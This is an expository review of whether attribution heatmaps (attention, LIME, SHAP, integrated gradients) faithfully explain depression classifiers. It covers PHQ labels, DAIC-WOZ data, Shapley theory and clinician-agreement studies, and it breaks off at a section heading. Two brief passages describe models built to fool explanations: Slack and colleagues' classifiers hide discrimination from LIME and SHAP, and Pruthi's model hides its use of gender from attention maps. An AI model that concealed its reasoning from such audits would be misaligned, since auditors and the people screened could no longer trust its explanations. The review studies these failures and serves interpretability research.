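# Whether explanations of depression classifiers are faithful to the model: causal tests and attribution heatmaps

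## Depression classifiers, explanations and the meaning of faithfulness

A depression classifier is a program that estimates, from a record of a person's speech, writing or physiology, whether the person has symptoms of depression or how severe they are. The record may be an interview transcript, social media posts, a voice recording, video of the face, answers to a questionnaire or an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Depression classifiers are usually meant for screening, or picking out people whom a clinician should examine.

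Many classifiers give an explanation along with the score. Often it is a heatmap, which shows the transcript with some words coloured more strongly than others. The colours alone can't establish whether the program gave its score because of those words, although a clinician who sees "exhausted" in deep red will naturally assume that it did.

### What the classifiers predict

Public competitions set many of the field's tasks. According to the survey *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025), teams in the 2013 AVEC challenge had to estimate the severity of depression from sound and video. Later rounds added text, starting in 2016, and included a yes-or-no version of the task. Newer systems chain several AI components. *HiMA-MDD* (2026), for instance, transcribes interview recordings, splits them into question-and-answer units, and uses one component to match those units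 to the items of a symptom questionnaire.

Models usually predict a score on such a questionnaire, commonly the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, which are self-report versions of the Patient Health Questionnaire. On the PHQ-8, people rate how often each of eight problems bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the maximum score is 24 (*Predicting Individual Depression Symptoms from Acoustic Features During Speech*, 2024). *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)*, a validation of the form in Madagascar, lists the problems as loss of interest, depressed mood, disturbed sleep, fatigue, changes in appetite, low self-esteem, poor concentration, and slowed or restless movement. The PHQ-9 adds a question on thoughts of death or self-harm, which raises the maximum to 27. Researchers commonly label everyone who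 scores 10 or more as depressed.

This label often doesn't match a diagnosis of major depression, which requires depressed mood or loss of interest. Someone can score 10 on the PHQ-9 without either symptom. Sleeping badly, feeling exhausted and having no appetite nearly every day add up to nine points, and a little trouble concentrating adds one. In one study, 580 primary-care patients filled in the PHQ-9, and a mental health professional who had not seen their answers interviewed them. The professional diagnosed major depression in 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more. In pooled data from 44 studies, 24.6% of people scored 10 or more, and 12.1% had major depression according to a structured diagnostic interview.

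Some datasets have better labels, such as one in the review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) that combines questionnaire scores with a clinical diagnosis. But where the label is a PHQ cutoff, even a perfect explanation of the classifier can only show how it predicts questionnaire answers.

### The DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC interviews

Much of the work on interviews uses one small dataset, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), recorded by the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California (USC ICT). An animated interviewer called Ellie asks the questions, and the "Wizard of Oz" is the person who controls her from another room. The 189 sessions last between 7 and 33 minutes and average 16 (USC ICT, *DAIC-WOZ Database*). The participants were US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area,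 according to *DAIC-WOZ*, a critical study of the dataset by Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024). Ellie's 191 fixed prompts range from questions about sleep to acknowledgements such as "uh huh".

Each session comes with a transcript, a sound recording and measurements of the face, gaze and head position. The documentation, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, gives the PHQ-8 total, the answers to each item and a label of depressed for totals of 10 or more. The standard split is 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (tuning and comparing versions) and 47 for the final test. Because the original test file had no depression labels, the earlier results that Burdisso and colleagues collected are for the 35 development interviews. Only 12 of those 35 participants are labelled depressed, so classifying one of these 12 differently changes the detection rate by about eight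 percentage points.

Some of the sessions are also flawed. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten with known problems, including transcripts out of sync with the audio, missing interviewer lines and a label that contradicts the PHQ-8 score. The paper treats the dataset as a controlled benchmark and draws no conclusions from it about clinical readiness, which seems appropriate for a dataset of this size.

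The extended version, E-DAIC, has 163 training, 56 development and 56 test interviews, about 73 hours based on the figures in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (2019). A human operator controls the interviewer, Ellie, in some sessions, and software runs her automatically in others. According to USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database* manual, the training and development sets include both kinds of session, while the test set has only automatic ones. A model's test score on E-DAIC therefore reflects a change in how Ellie is controlled as well as a change of participants.

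ANDROIDS, an Italian dataset of 64 people with depression and 52 controls, is a useful contrast because clinicians made the diagnoses using DSM-5, the standard psychiatric manual. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) compares all three datasets.

### A heatmap and four ways to compute one

Suppose that Ellie asks a participant about sleep, and the answer is: "Not well. I wake at four and lie there. I'm tired all day, but work is fine." An imaginary classifier puts the probability that this person has a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more at 0.60. It flags anyone above 0.50. The heatmap might look like this, with red for words that push the output up and blue for words that push it down:

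| Words in the answer | Attribution score | Colour on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Not well. | 0.00 | none |
| I wake at four | +0.20 | strong red |
| and lie there. | 0.00 | none |
| I'm tired all day, | +0.20 | strong red |
| but work is fine. | −0.10 | pale blue |

This classifier is simple enough to write out in full. It starts at 0.30, adds 0.40 if the answer mentions early waking or tiredness (mentioning both adds nothing extra), and subtracts 0.10 for "work is fine". Nobody can write out a real neural network this way, so people use attribution methods, which score each word or feature by its contribution to one prediction.

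A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes **attention weights** as it runs. Each layer updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from other words, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. For each word being updated, the weights add up to one and are never negative. They therefore can't distinguish a phrase that raises the output from one that lowers it, so a heatmap could highlight "work is fine" as strongly as "tired all day". A network also has many sets of weights in many layers, and whoever draws the heatmap has to pick one or average them.

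**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of the answer with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The copies most similar to the original count most in the fit. The colours show the weights in that sum, so they describe the classifier only as well as the sum approximates it for texts close to this answer. In the example, LIME would give "tired all day" a score of 0.20 if all copies counted equally. When closer copies count more, the score would be lower, because those copies usually still contain the phrase about waking at four.

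**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) is based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. The method starts with an empty answer and adds the phrases one at a time, in every possible order. A phrase's SHAP value is the average change in the output when that phrase is added. "Tired all day" adds 0.40 if it comes before "I wake at four" and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average is 0.20. The values of all the phrases add up to the difference between the output for the full answer and the output for the empty one, here 0.60 minus 0.30. A long transcript has too many possible orders to try them all, so software has to estimate the average. Someone also has to choose what replaces a missing word.

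**Integrated gradients** does look inside the network, which represents each word as a list of numbers. The method starts from a blank baseline input and moves in small steps towards the real one. At each step it computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a word's numbers change slightly. It then averages the gradients along the path and multiplies by the total change in the word's numbers. In a smooth version of the imaginary classifier, the gradient for "tired all day" starts at 0.40 and shrinks to zero by the end, because by then the other phrase has the same effect. The average is 0.20 again.

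### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work often treated as one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, meaning what the model used to reach its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without making sense to its readers, or the reverse. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) give an extreme case of each in their survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. A printout of every number in the network would be perfectly faithful but of no use to anyone. For the second case, one could ask the intended readers which features they would rely on and present their answer as the explanation. For depression, that would mean asking psychiatrists to mark the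 telling words in a transcript and making a heatmap from them. The psychiatrists would find the heatmap sensible, but it would be the same for every classifier because it does not depend on the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap, because highlighted punctuation would warn them that a prediction was bad, but the heatmap has no connection with how the model works. Clinicians' approval of an explanation is therefore not evidence that it is faithful, and neither is an improvement in their decisions, though the improvement would be valuable in itself.

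Explanations of real models can be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. The attention heatmap therefore did not show the model's reliance on gender. The experiment did not involve depression, but the concern also applies to depression classifiers, since Burdisso and colleagues note that gender bias had already inflated published results on DAIC-WOZ.

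When a heatmap highlights an implausible word such as "um", the classifier may really rely on hesitation, or the method may have picked out the wrong word. A reader cannot tell which by looking at the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since a person who could already see what the model was doing would not need the explanation.

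They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to establish whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. There is less agreement on how to measure this. Lyu and colleagues found no agreed formal definition, and researchers tend to define faithfulness by whichever test they run. Under one proposal, two models with the same outputs must share the same reasoning, so a good method should explain them alike. Lyu and colleagues reject this, giving the counterexample that different sorting algorithms return the same list through entirely different steps.

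Even an explanation that is faithful by construction can mislead. Some text classifiers use a selector to highlight words and a predictor that sees only those words. But the selector may already have made the decision and passed it on through its choice of words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether this could happen by training a separate network to predict the model's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. For one such model, on film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the positions carried information about the decision, but, as they acknowledge, it does not prove that the predictor used it. They then restate faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model.

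### What "why" can mean

Causality needs some care here, because "Why did this person get 0.60?" has at least three readings:

- Why did the model give this score?
- Why is this person depressed?
- Is the score right?

The model's computation explains its output. For the imaginary classifier, the rule that starts at 0.30 is the full explanation, and facts about the participant's life could not add to it.

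Why a person is depressed, if they are, depends on illness, circumstances and history. A participant may wake at four because of depression, the lost sleep may be worsening the depression, or there may be a newborn in the house. Analysing the classifier cannot show which of these is true. But a heatmap with "I wake at four" in red looks somewhat like a finding about the participant, which is partly why such heatmaps are appealing and dangerous.

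Checking whether the score is right requires comparing it with something outside the model, either the PHQ-8 total or, better, a diagnostic interview. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct labels at all, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A score can also be right for a bad reason. Burdisso and colleagues showed that a model can separate depressed from non-depressed participants in DAIC-WOZ using only the questions asked by Ellie, the virtual interviewer.

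Researchers draw the same distinction for AI systems that cite documents. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. If a model answers from memory and then adds a source that agrees, the citation meets only the first condition. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The task was question answering, not psychiatry, but a clinician's heatmap could fail in the same way, by highlighting a real symptom in the transcript that did not affect the score.

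From here on, "causal" refers to what causes the model's output. A model can also contain information that does not affect its output. Language models, for example, encode the tense and number of words even when the task does not use them. Lyu and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to assume that a model uses all the information it encodes. A depression classifier might likewise encode enough information to reveal a participant's age without using it to classify them.

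### Attribution scores and measured effects

An attribution score is calculated by applying a formula to a model. To measure an effect, someone changes the input or the model's internals and records what happens to the output. The two differ for the imaginary classifier, where both are easy to work out, so an attribution score can't be assumed to estimate the measured effect.

| Words deleted | New output | Change |
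|---|---|---|
| "I'm tired all day" | 0.60 | none |
| "I wake at four" | 0.60 | none |
| both of these | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| "but work is fine" | 0.70 | +0.10 |

SHAP gives "tired all day" a score of 0.20, but deleting the phrase doesn't change the model's output. Both results are correct. SHAP divides the credit fairly between two phrases, either of which is enough for the full effect, while deletion measures the effect of removing one phrase when the other remains. "Work is fine" affects the output independently of the other phrases, so its SHAP score and the change from deleting it are the same size.

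Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who treat heatmaps as explanations assume that the parts of an input contribute separately. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and they regard a heatmap as a testable claim about which parts mattered. The assumption looks especially doubtful when people talk about depression, because symptoms come in clusters. A person who sleeps badly will probably mention tiredness, low energy and poor concentration within a few sentences.

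A clinician might know that this participant has an underactive thyroid, which would account for the tiredness. Seeing +0.20 on "tired all day", the clinician might naturally subtract it from 0.60, get 0.40, and conclude that the participant would fall below the 0.50 cutoff but for the thyroid. That conclusion is wrong, because the classifier gives 0.60 with or without those words. The numbers on the screen were correct, but the clinician needed to know what the output would have been had the participant not mentioned being tired, which only an intervention on the input can show.

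Measured effects can also be misread. Tiredness alone would be enough to keep the classifier's output at 0.60, but a clinician who learned only that deleting "tired all day" changes nothing could easily conclude that the classifier ignores tiredness.

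## What theory says attribution scores can show

For the imaginary sleep classifier, the SHAP score for "tired all day" did not match the effect of deleting the phrase. The mismatch comes from the formula for the Shapley value, not from that particular classifier, and two even simpler classifiers show where it arises.

### The Shapley formula, worked out twice

Take a model with d features. Let v(S) be its output when it receives only the features in some group S, with stand-in values for the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

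φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output when i joins. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula is the average over orders from the sleep example, written out in full. With two features, i can join either an empty group or the other feature, and each case has a weight of one half.

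Suppose a patient reports both insomnia and low mood, and that a missing symptom counts as one the patient doesn't have. An "either" classifier flags anyone with at least one of the two symptoms, while a "both" classifier flags only people with both. Each classifier outputs 1 when it flags someone.

| Symptoms the model receives | "Either" classifier | "Both" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
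| insomnia only | 1 | 0 |
| low mood only | 1 | 0 |
| insomnia and low mood | 1 | 1 |

In the "either" classifier, insomnia adds 1 when it joins an empty group and 0 when it joins low mood, so its Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. In the "both" classifier, it adds 0 to the empty group and 1 to low mood, so its value is again 0.5. The same calculation gives low mood 0.5 in each classifier. A clinician would therefore see identical heatmaps for the two classifiers, but if the patient turned out not to have insomnia, only the "either" classifier would still flag them.

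These values are exact, so computing them more carefully wouldn't help. A classifier that takes two yes-or-no symptoms has four possible inputs, and describing its behaviour fully takes four outputs, but the explanation has only two numbers. With 20 symptoms, there would be over a million outputs and only 20 numbers, so very different classifiers can have the same scores.

### The choice of baseline

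The scores of 0.5 also depend on treating a missing symptom as absent, which makes a person with neither symptom the baseline. Sarpong and Commey analyze the "both" rule as the product of two inputs and then change the baseline. In this example, the new baseline is a person with insomnia but not low mood. Low mood now gets a score of 1 and insomnia gets 0, although neither the classifier nor the patient has changed. The "either" classifier gives both symptoms 0 because it already flags the baseline person. The scores now differ between the two classifiers, but only because using this baseline amounts to deleting low mood and looking at the output.

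Software often compares the patient with a group of people instead of a single person. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background group. Suppose that half of the group has insomnia and half has low mood, independently. Each symptom then scores 0.125 in the "either" classifier and 0.375 in the "both" classifier. The "either" score is lower because that rule already flags three quarters of the group, which leaves only 0.25 to divide between the symptoms. The low score therefore reflects how common the flag is in the group, and does not show that insomnia has little influence on the classifier.

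For real networks, the choice of baseline can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and others in which integrated gradients gave most features the opposite sign when the baseline changed from an all-zero input to an average one. They don't count this as a failure of the method as long as the researcher states the baseline, and that seems right. But a clinician reading a heatmap of a transcript can rarely see what the words were compared with.

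### Symptoms that occur together

Correlated symptoms raise a harder problem. Suppose a classifier uses only low mood, and half of the people in the data have both low mood and insomnia while the other half have neither. The patient has both. To compute v(S) when S leaves out low mood, the software has to fill in a value for it, which it can do in two ways.

*Conditional* Shapley values fill in missing features using people who resemble the patient on the known features. Everyone with insomnia in these data also has low mood, so when insomnia is the known feature, the method fills in low mood and the output is 1. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in missing features using everyone, whatever the patient's other features. Half the people in the data have low mood, so the average output is 0.5.

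| Known symptoms | v(S), conditional | v(S), interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| insomnia only | 1 | 0.5 |
| low mood only | 1 | 1 |
| insomnia and low mood | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of insomnia** | **0.25** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of low mood** | **0.25** | **0.5** |

The conditional version gives half the credit to a symptom that the classifier never uses. The arithmetic comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who used it in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for the interventional version. Their argument starts from the fact that a program's inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one input, one sets it by hand and leaves the others as they would have been. Learning that a patient has insomnia, by contrast, also changes what one expects about the patient's mood.

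This argument is convincing for questions about what the classifier used, but a heatmap labeled "SHAP" may show either version. Janzing and colleagues recount that the original SHAP paper defined the scores conditionally but approximated them with the easier interventional calculation. They think the approximation was the right method, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to correct it.

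To break the correlation, the interventional version has to run the classifier on people with low mood and no insomnia, who don't exist in these data. That doesn't matter for a rule that ignores insomnia, but a neural network's outputs for combinations absent from its training data may be close to arbitrary, and the average includes those outputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this weakness. Slack and others built models that discriminated against real people but gave unbiased outputs on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations showed no sign of discrimination.

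Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible combinations of patient features, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that they require modeling how the features relate to one another. For an interview, that would mean modeling what else a patient would probably have said, and errors in that model would end up in the explanation of the classifier.

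Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and conditional Shapley values each have their uses. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Interventional values gave no credit to body mass index, which was not an input, but conditional values did because it correlates with the inputs. In a second experiment, they ranked the features behind each loan applicant's predicted risk of default, then reset them to the average one by one. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

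The conditional version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated set. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit to correlated genes the model had not picked. They can also help uncover bias when a model has no access to a sensitive attribute but uses proxies for it. But a clinician who wants to know what this classifier used needs the interventional version.

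### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

People who defend Shapley values have a real theorem behind them. Once someone has fixed v, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies four conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.
- Two features that make the same difference to every group get the same score.
- A feature that makes no difference to any group gets zero.
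- If v is a weighted sum of two other such functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

These conditions apply to v, which is not quite the same as the model. The conditional version can therefore meet all of them and still give 0.25 to insomnia, a symptom the model doesn't use, because knowing about insomnia changes what the software fills in, which changes v. Under the interventional version, an unused feature doesn't affect v, so its exact score is always zero.

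If a feature such as gender has an exact interventional score other than zero, the model uses that feature somewhere. Software has to estimate the scores when there are many features, so a very small value may just be sampling error. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. For example, a rule might flag people who have exactly one of two symptoms. For a patient with both, compared against a baseline of neither, each symptom adds 1 when it is introduced first and subtracts 1 when it is introduced second. Both scores therefore average to zero, even though removing either symptom would change the decision.

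In a linear model, resetting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the size of the feature's interventional score. Chen and colleagues note that this score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. The match would hold for a simple weighted sum of questionnaire items, but it is not guaranteed when the effect of one symptom depends on another.

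Several critics hold that the scores can mislead even about which features matter. They call a feature *irrelevant* to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of the patient's features that guarantees the output. The "either" classifier is a mild example. For a patient with low mood but no insomnia, low mood alone guarantees the flag, so the absence of insomnia is irrelevant. The absence of insomnia still scores −0.125 against the background group in which each symptom is independently present half of the time.

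*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a more troubling example, a small decision tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) then proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no classifiers with any number of inputs. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), this happens because Shapley values average over regions of the input space that have no bearing on the prediction. Changing the model's outputs in those regions can shift the scores to almost any value.

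The score of −0.125 is defensible as an average meant to include other kinds of people, since not having insomnia does make a flag less likely when nothing else is known about a person. But it describes patients in general, while the clinician is looking at a particular patient whose low mood is already known. The published trees are also constructed examples, and how often trained depression classifiers behave like them is an open question.

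### The impossibility results

The best-known negative theorem is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024). It covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, and *linear*, meaning that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' scores. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

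If a classifier uses only hours of sleep, the attribution score for sleep doesn't show whether an extra hour would lower the output. For example, a patient who sleeps five hours gets an output of 0.6, and the average output in the background group is 0.3. Because sleep is the only input, completeness requires its score to be the whole difference, +0.3, whatever the classifier's output at six hours. The score is the same whether the output falls steadily as sleep increases or rises between five and six hours and drops only after seven.

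The theorem concerns what a score can guarantee and doesn't imply that every SHAP heatmap is wrong. It applies only to inputs that can take many values, such as hours of sleep, vocal pitch or speaking rate. It doesn't cover yes-or-no symptoms, because a single yes-or-no input has no third value at which the model's output could change unexpectedly. But scores can still fail to distinguish between models that use only yes-or-no inputs, as the identical scores for the "either" and "both" classifiers show.

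The theorem does not apply to linear models or to questions about very small changes, which the gradient can answer. The most practical way around it is to ask a specific question and run the model to answer it. To find out whether six hours of sleep instead of five would bring the patient below the cutoff, one changes the number and checks the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that simple repeated model evaluations can outperform much more complex attribution methods once someone has defined the task. Editing what a patient says is harder than editing a number because the edited answer has to remain something a patient might say.

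*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) calls a method *qualitatively faithful* if its scores have the right sign, whatever their size. Raising a feature with a positive score should raise the output, and raising one with a negative score should lower it. In the strict version, a score of zero must also mean that the feature has no effect. This stricter standard cannot be met at every input for some classifiers whose output falls and then rises as a feature increases.

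Their example also works for sleep, since depression can involve sleeping too little or too much. Let x be the number of hours by which someone's sleep differs from a typical night, and let the classifier apply the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to x². The output is 0.56 for a patient who sleeps half an hour too little, 0.50 at the typical amount and 0.73 at an hour too much. For the patient who is half an hour short, a little more sleep lowers the output, so the score should be negative. But an hour and a half more raises the output, so the score should also be positive. A score of zero would be wrong too, because sleep affects the output. Without the strict version, a method could pass by giving every feature a zero.

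If a classifier is smooth and its output only rises or only falls with each feature, the gradient never has the wrong sign. For any other smooth classifier, a non-zero gradient has the right sign close to the patient's own value, though that range may be tiny. Both results assume continuous inputs, so they suit acoustic measurements better than words, which are either present or absent.

Potyka and colleagues also tested several methods on logistic regression models for diabetes, forged banknotes and breast cancer. The rank correlation between SHAP scores and the models' weights was at most 0.27, while LIME's was at least 0.97. The comparison is partly unfair to SHAP, because a SHAP score reflects how far a person's value is from the background as well as the weight. A feature with a large weight should therefore score close to zero for someone who is average on it. The result is better evidence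 that people shouldn't read SHAP scores as weights than that the scores are wrong.

A newer theorem concerns what happens when developers retrain a classifier. If insomnia and tiredness carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that leans on insomnia and the next a model that leans on tiredness, with no difference in accuracy. A ranking that matches each model has to flip between runs, and a ranking that stays put is wrong for one of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. By "complete" they mean that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. (They summarise Bilodeau's theorem as saying that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties.)

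In their survey of 77 public datasets, the ranking was unstable in 68%. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter for a task. It is less useful to a clinician who uses a single classifier, because the average may not describe any of the 25 models. The theorem also uses "faithful" in a weaker sense, meaning only that the ranking agrees with the model's own attribution scores.

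### Common misreadings

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim that applied papers base on attribution scores, none of which the scores support without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature caused the prediction. Insomnia had a score of 0.5 in the "either" classifier, yet the classifier would have flagged the patient for low mood alone. They say the problem is that attribution methods measure associations, which is a little too sweeping, because Janzing and colleagues showed that interventional Shapley values do come from interventions on the input. The problem arises because each score averages the effects of many such interventions, and this average need not equal the effect of the one change the clinician has in mind.

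A feature's score also does not measure how much the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. The +0.3 for five hours of sleep covered the whole difference between this patient and the background group, and with that same score, an extra hour of sleep could raise or lower the output.

Papers also treat a high score as a finding about the illness. *Explainable AI for Depression Detection and Severity Classification From Activity Data* (Ahmed, Brahmacharimayum and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on wrist-worn activity recordings, and the best one separated depressed from non-depressed participants with 84.94% accuracy. SHAP and LIME ranked three features highest: the average strength of the rhythms in the activity signal, age, and how closely activity resembled itself at different time lags. The abstract presents this as "highlighting circadian disruptions' role in depression".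 But the ranking describes the classifier, and the rhythm features might reflect something other than depression, such as the participants' working hours.

A model can also predict depression better by using a variable that is unrelated to it. For example, if a speech classifier relies on how quietly people talk, and some rooms are noisier than others, it could improve its predictions by measuring the background noise and subtracting it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such a variable a *suppressor* and criticises SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients for giving it importance although it has no statistical association with the target. The criticism is right if someone reads the heatmap as a list of symptoms, but a high score for background noise would correctly show that the classifier used it.

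## Agreement with clinicians and between explanation methods

Depression researchers rely heavily on attribution scores despite these limits. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) covers 20 studies that detected depression with standard classifiers, mostly from health records and questionnaires. Fourteen studies (70%) used SHAP and three (15%) used LIME, with one study counted in both groups. The review's table shows that four studies (20%) used neither, but its text gives 10%.

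The review recorded only whether a study used each method and reports no tests of faithfulness, so we can't tell from it how many of the 20 studies ran one. Trelles and colleagues attribute SHAP's popularity to its mathematical guarantees. They illustrate its value with a patient whose high risk comes from insomnia (20%), loss of pleasure (35%), earlier treatment (18%) and other factors. But the "either" and "both" classifiers got identical scores despite those guarantees.

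They also found that classifiers performed better in studies that combined SHAP with LIME (p = 0.021). They sensibly attribute this to more careful research and not to the explanations. But their table lists only one study that combined the two methods, which is too few to support even that conclusion.

When depression researchers do evaluate an explanation, they commonly check whether it agrees with something else, such as a clinician's opinion, words an expert marked, or a second explanation method.

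### Ratings by clinicians and other readers

Saidi and Almulla (2026), in *R-GCRED*, built a system that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to search a transcript for symptoms. Each finding names a symptom, quotes up to 25 words as evidence, and records how intense the symptom is and whether the quotation supports or contradicts it. A small neural network then predicts depression from counts and averages of these findings. People rated the findings alongside SHAP and LIME explanations, apparently on a scale of 1 to 5:

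| Criterion | LIME | SHAP | R-GCRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable to the text | 3.38 | 3.72 | 4.61 |
| Relevant to symptoms | 3.45 | 3.69 | 4.52 |
| Clear | 3.51 | 3.77 | 4.39 |
| Useful for decisions | 3.34 | 3.55 | 4.31 |
| **Overall** | **3.42** | **3.68** | **4.46** |

The paper doesn't identify these raters. It describes one criterion close to faithfulness, whether the explanation matches the evidence behind the prediction, but the results have no column for it. The ratings therefore show, unsurprisingly, that raters preferred a quotation labelled with a symptom over a list of influential words.

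In a separate exercise, two psychologists and a psychiatrist, one of them a co-author, compared 120 findings with the source text and gave them an average rating of 4.04 out of 5. They ignored the system's predictions because they were judging only whether the findings were accurate, so their ratings do not show whether the network used the findings.

R-GCRED has an advantage over a heatmap added afterwards because its network receives only the findings. A remark can't affect the prediction unless GPT-4.1 turns it into a finding. But a reader still can't tell which findings affected the score. The number of symptoms GPT-4.1 reports might also encode an overall assessment of the participant, much as the film review selector's choice of words could encode a decision.

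Clinicians also judged the explanations in Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*. The models in this study predict whether a Reddit post shows any of the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory (another standard questionnaire) and quote the words that support the prediction. Two psychologists and a speech therapist assessed 209 explanations from one model and found 73%, 53% and 77% of them relevant. All three agreed that 86 explanations were relevant and that 25 were not.

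Pairs of judges agreed 69% of the time on average. If they had accepted explanations at the same rates without reading them, they would have agreed about 55% of the time. Clinicians' approval is therefore a rather unreliable standard.

The judges counted an explanation as relevant if it gave evidence of a depressive symptom in the post. They rejected one in which the writer couldn't help thinking about someone's death, because it said nothing about the writer's own symptoms. But a classifier might well react to any mention of death. If this one did, the rejected explanation described the model accurately, and a clinician would want to see it.

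The definition also does not account for classifier errors. If the classifier flags a post that contains no symptoms, no quotation can count as relevant, even though someone needs to know what the classifier used in such cases.

### Overlap with marked words

Experts can also mark the words that signal depression in advance, which lets software score any number of explanations. Zirikly and Dredze (2022) did this for 105 depressive tweets in *Explaining Models of Mental Health via Clinically Grounded Auxiliary Tasks*. An annotator with experience in mental health research marked the words, and a second annotator with a psychology degree checked a sample. Zirikly and Dredze then counted how many of the marked terms matched, at least in part, the ten words that LIME ranked highest for each tweet.

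LIME recovered 61% of the marked terms for a logistic regression, 52% for a neural network that also predicted the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and 27% for a plain neural network. The plain network flagged practically every tweet in the test set. It caught all 377 depressive tweets, but only 25% of the tweets it flagged were depressive, the same share as in the test set. The words in a tweet made almost no difference to the network's decisions, so LIME may have explained the network correctly even though it missed most of the marked terms.

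The marks also depend on what the annotator found most telling. In one tweet, the annotator marked "existence is pointless" and "everything is hurting me" but not the writer's remark about being unable to sleep. If a classifier flagged this tweet because of that remark, an accurate list of its most influential words could miss both marked phrases and score zero.

Bao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, although they designed their comparison for another purpose. In two of their systems, a single model generates both the classification and the explanation. In three others, one model classifies the post and a separate model, trained on sentences that annotators had marked, selects the quotation. The second model receives the first model's decision to flag the post, but no information about how the first model reached it.

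Overlap with the marked words was about the same for both designs. On a word-by-word measure from 0 to 1, the single models averaged 0.40 and 0.42, and the pairs averaged 0.39 to 0.40. An explainer with no access to the classifier's reasoning therefore did about as well as a model explaining itself. Replacing the classifier in a pair with a different one would not change the explanation for any post that both classifiers flagged. Overlap with marked words therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier, and the same objection applies to later studies that judged language models against marked symptom spans.

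### A "causal" explanation learned from annotations

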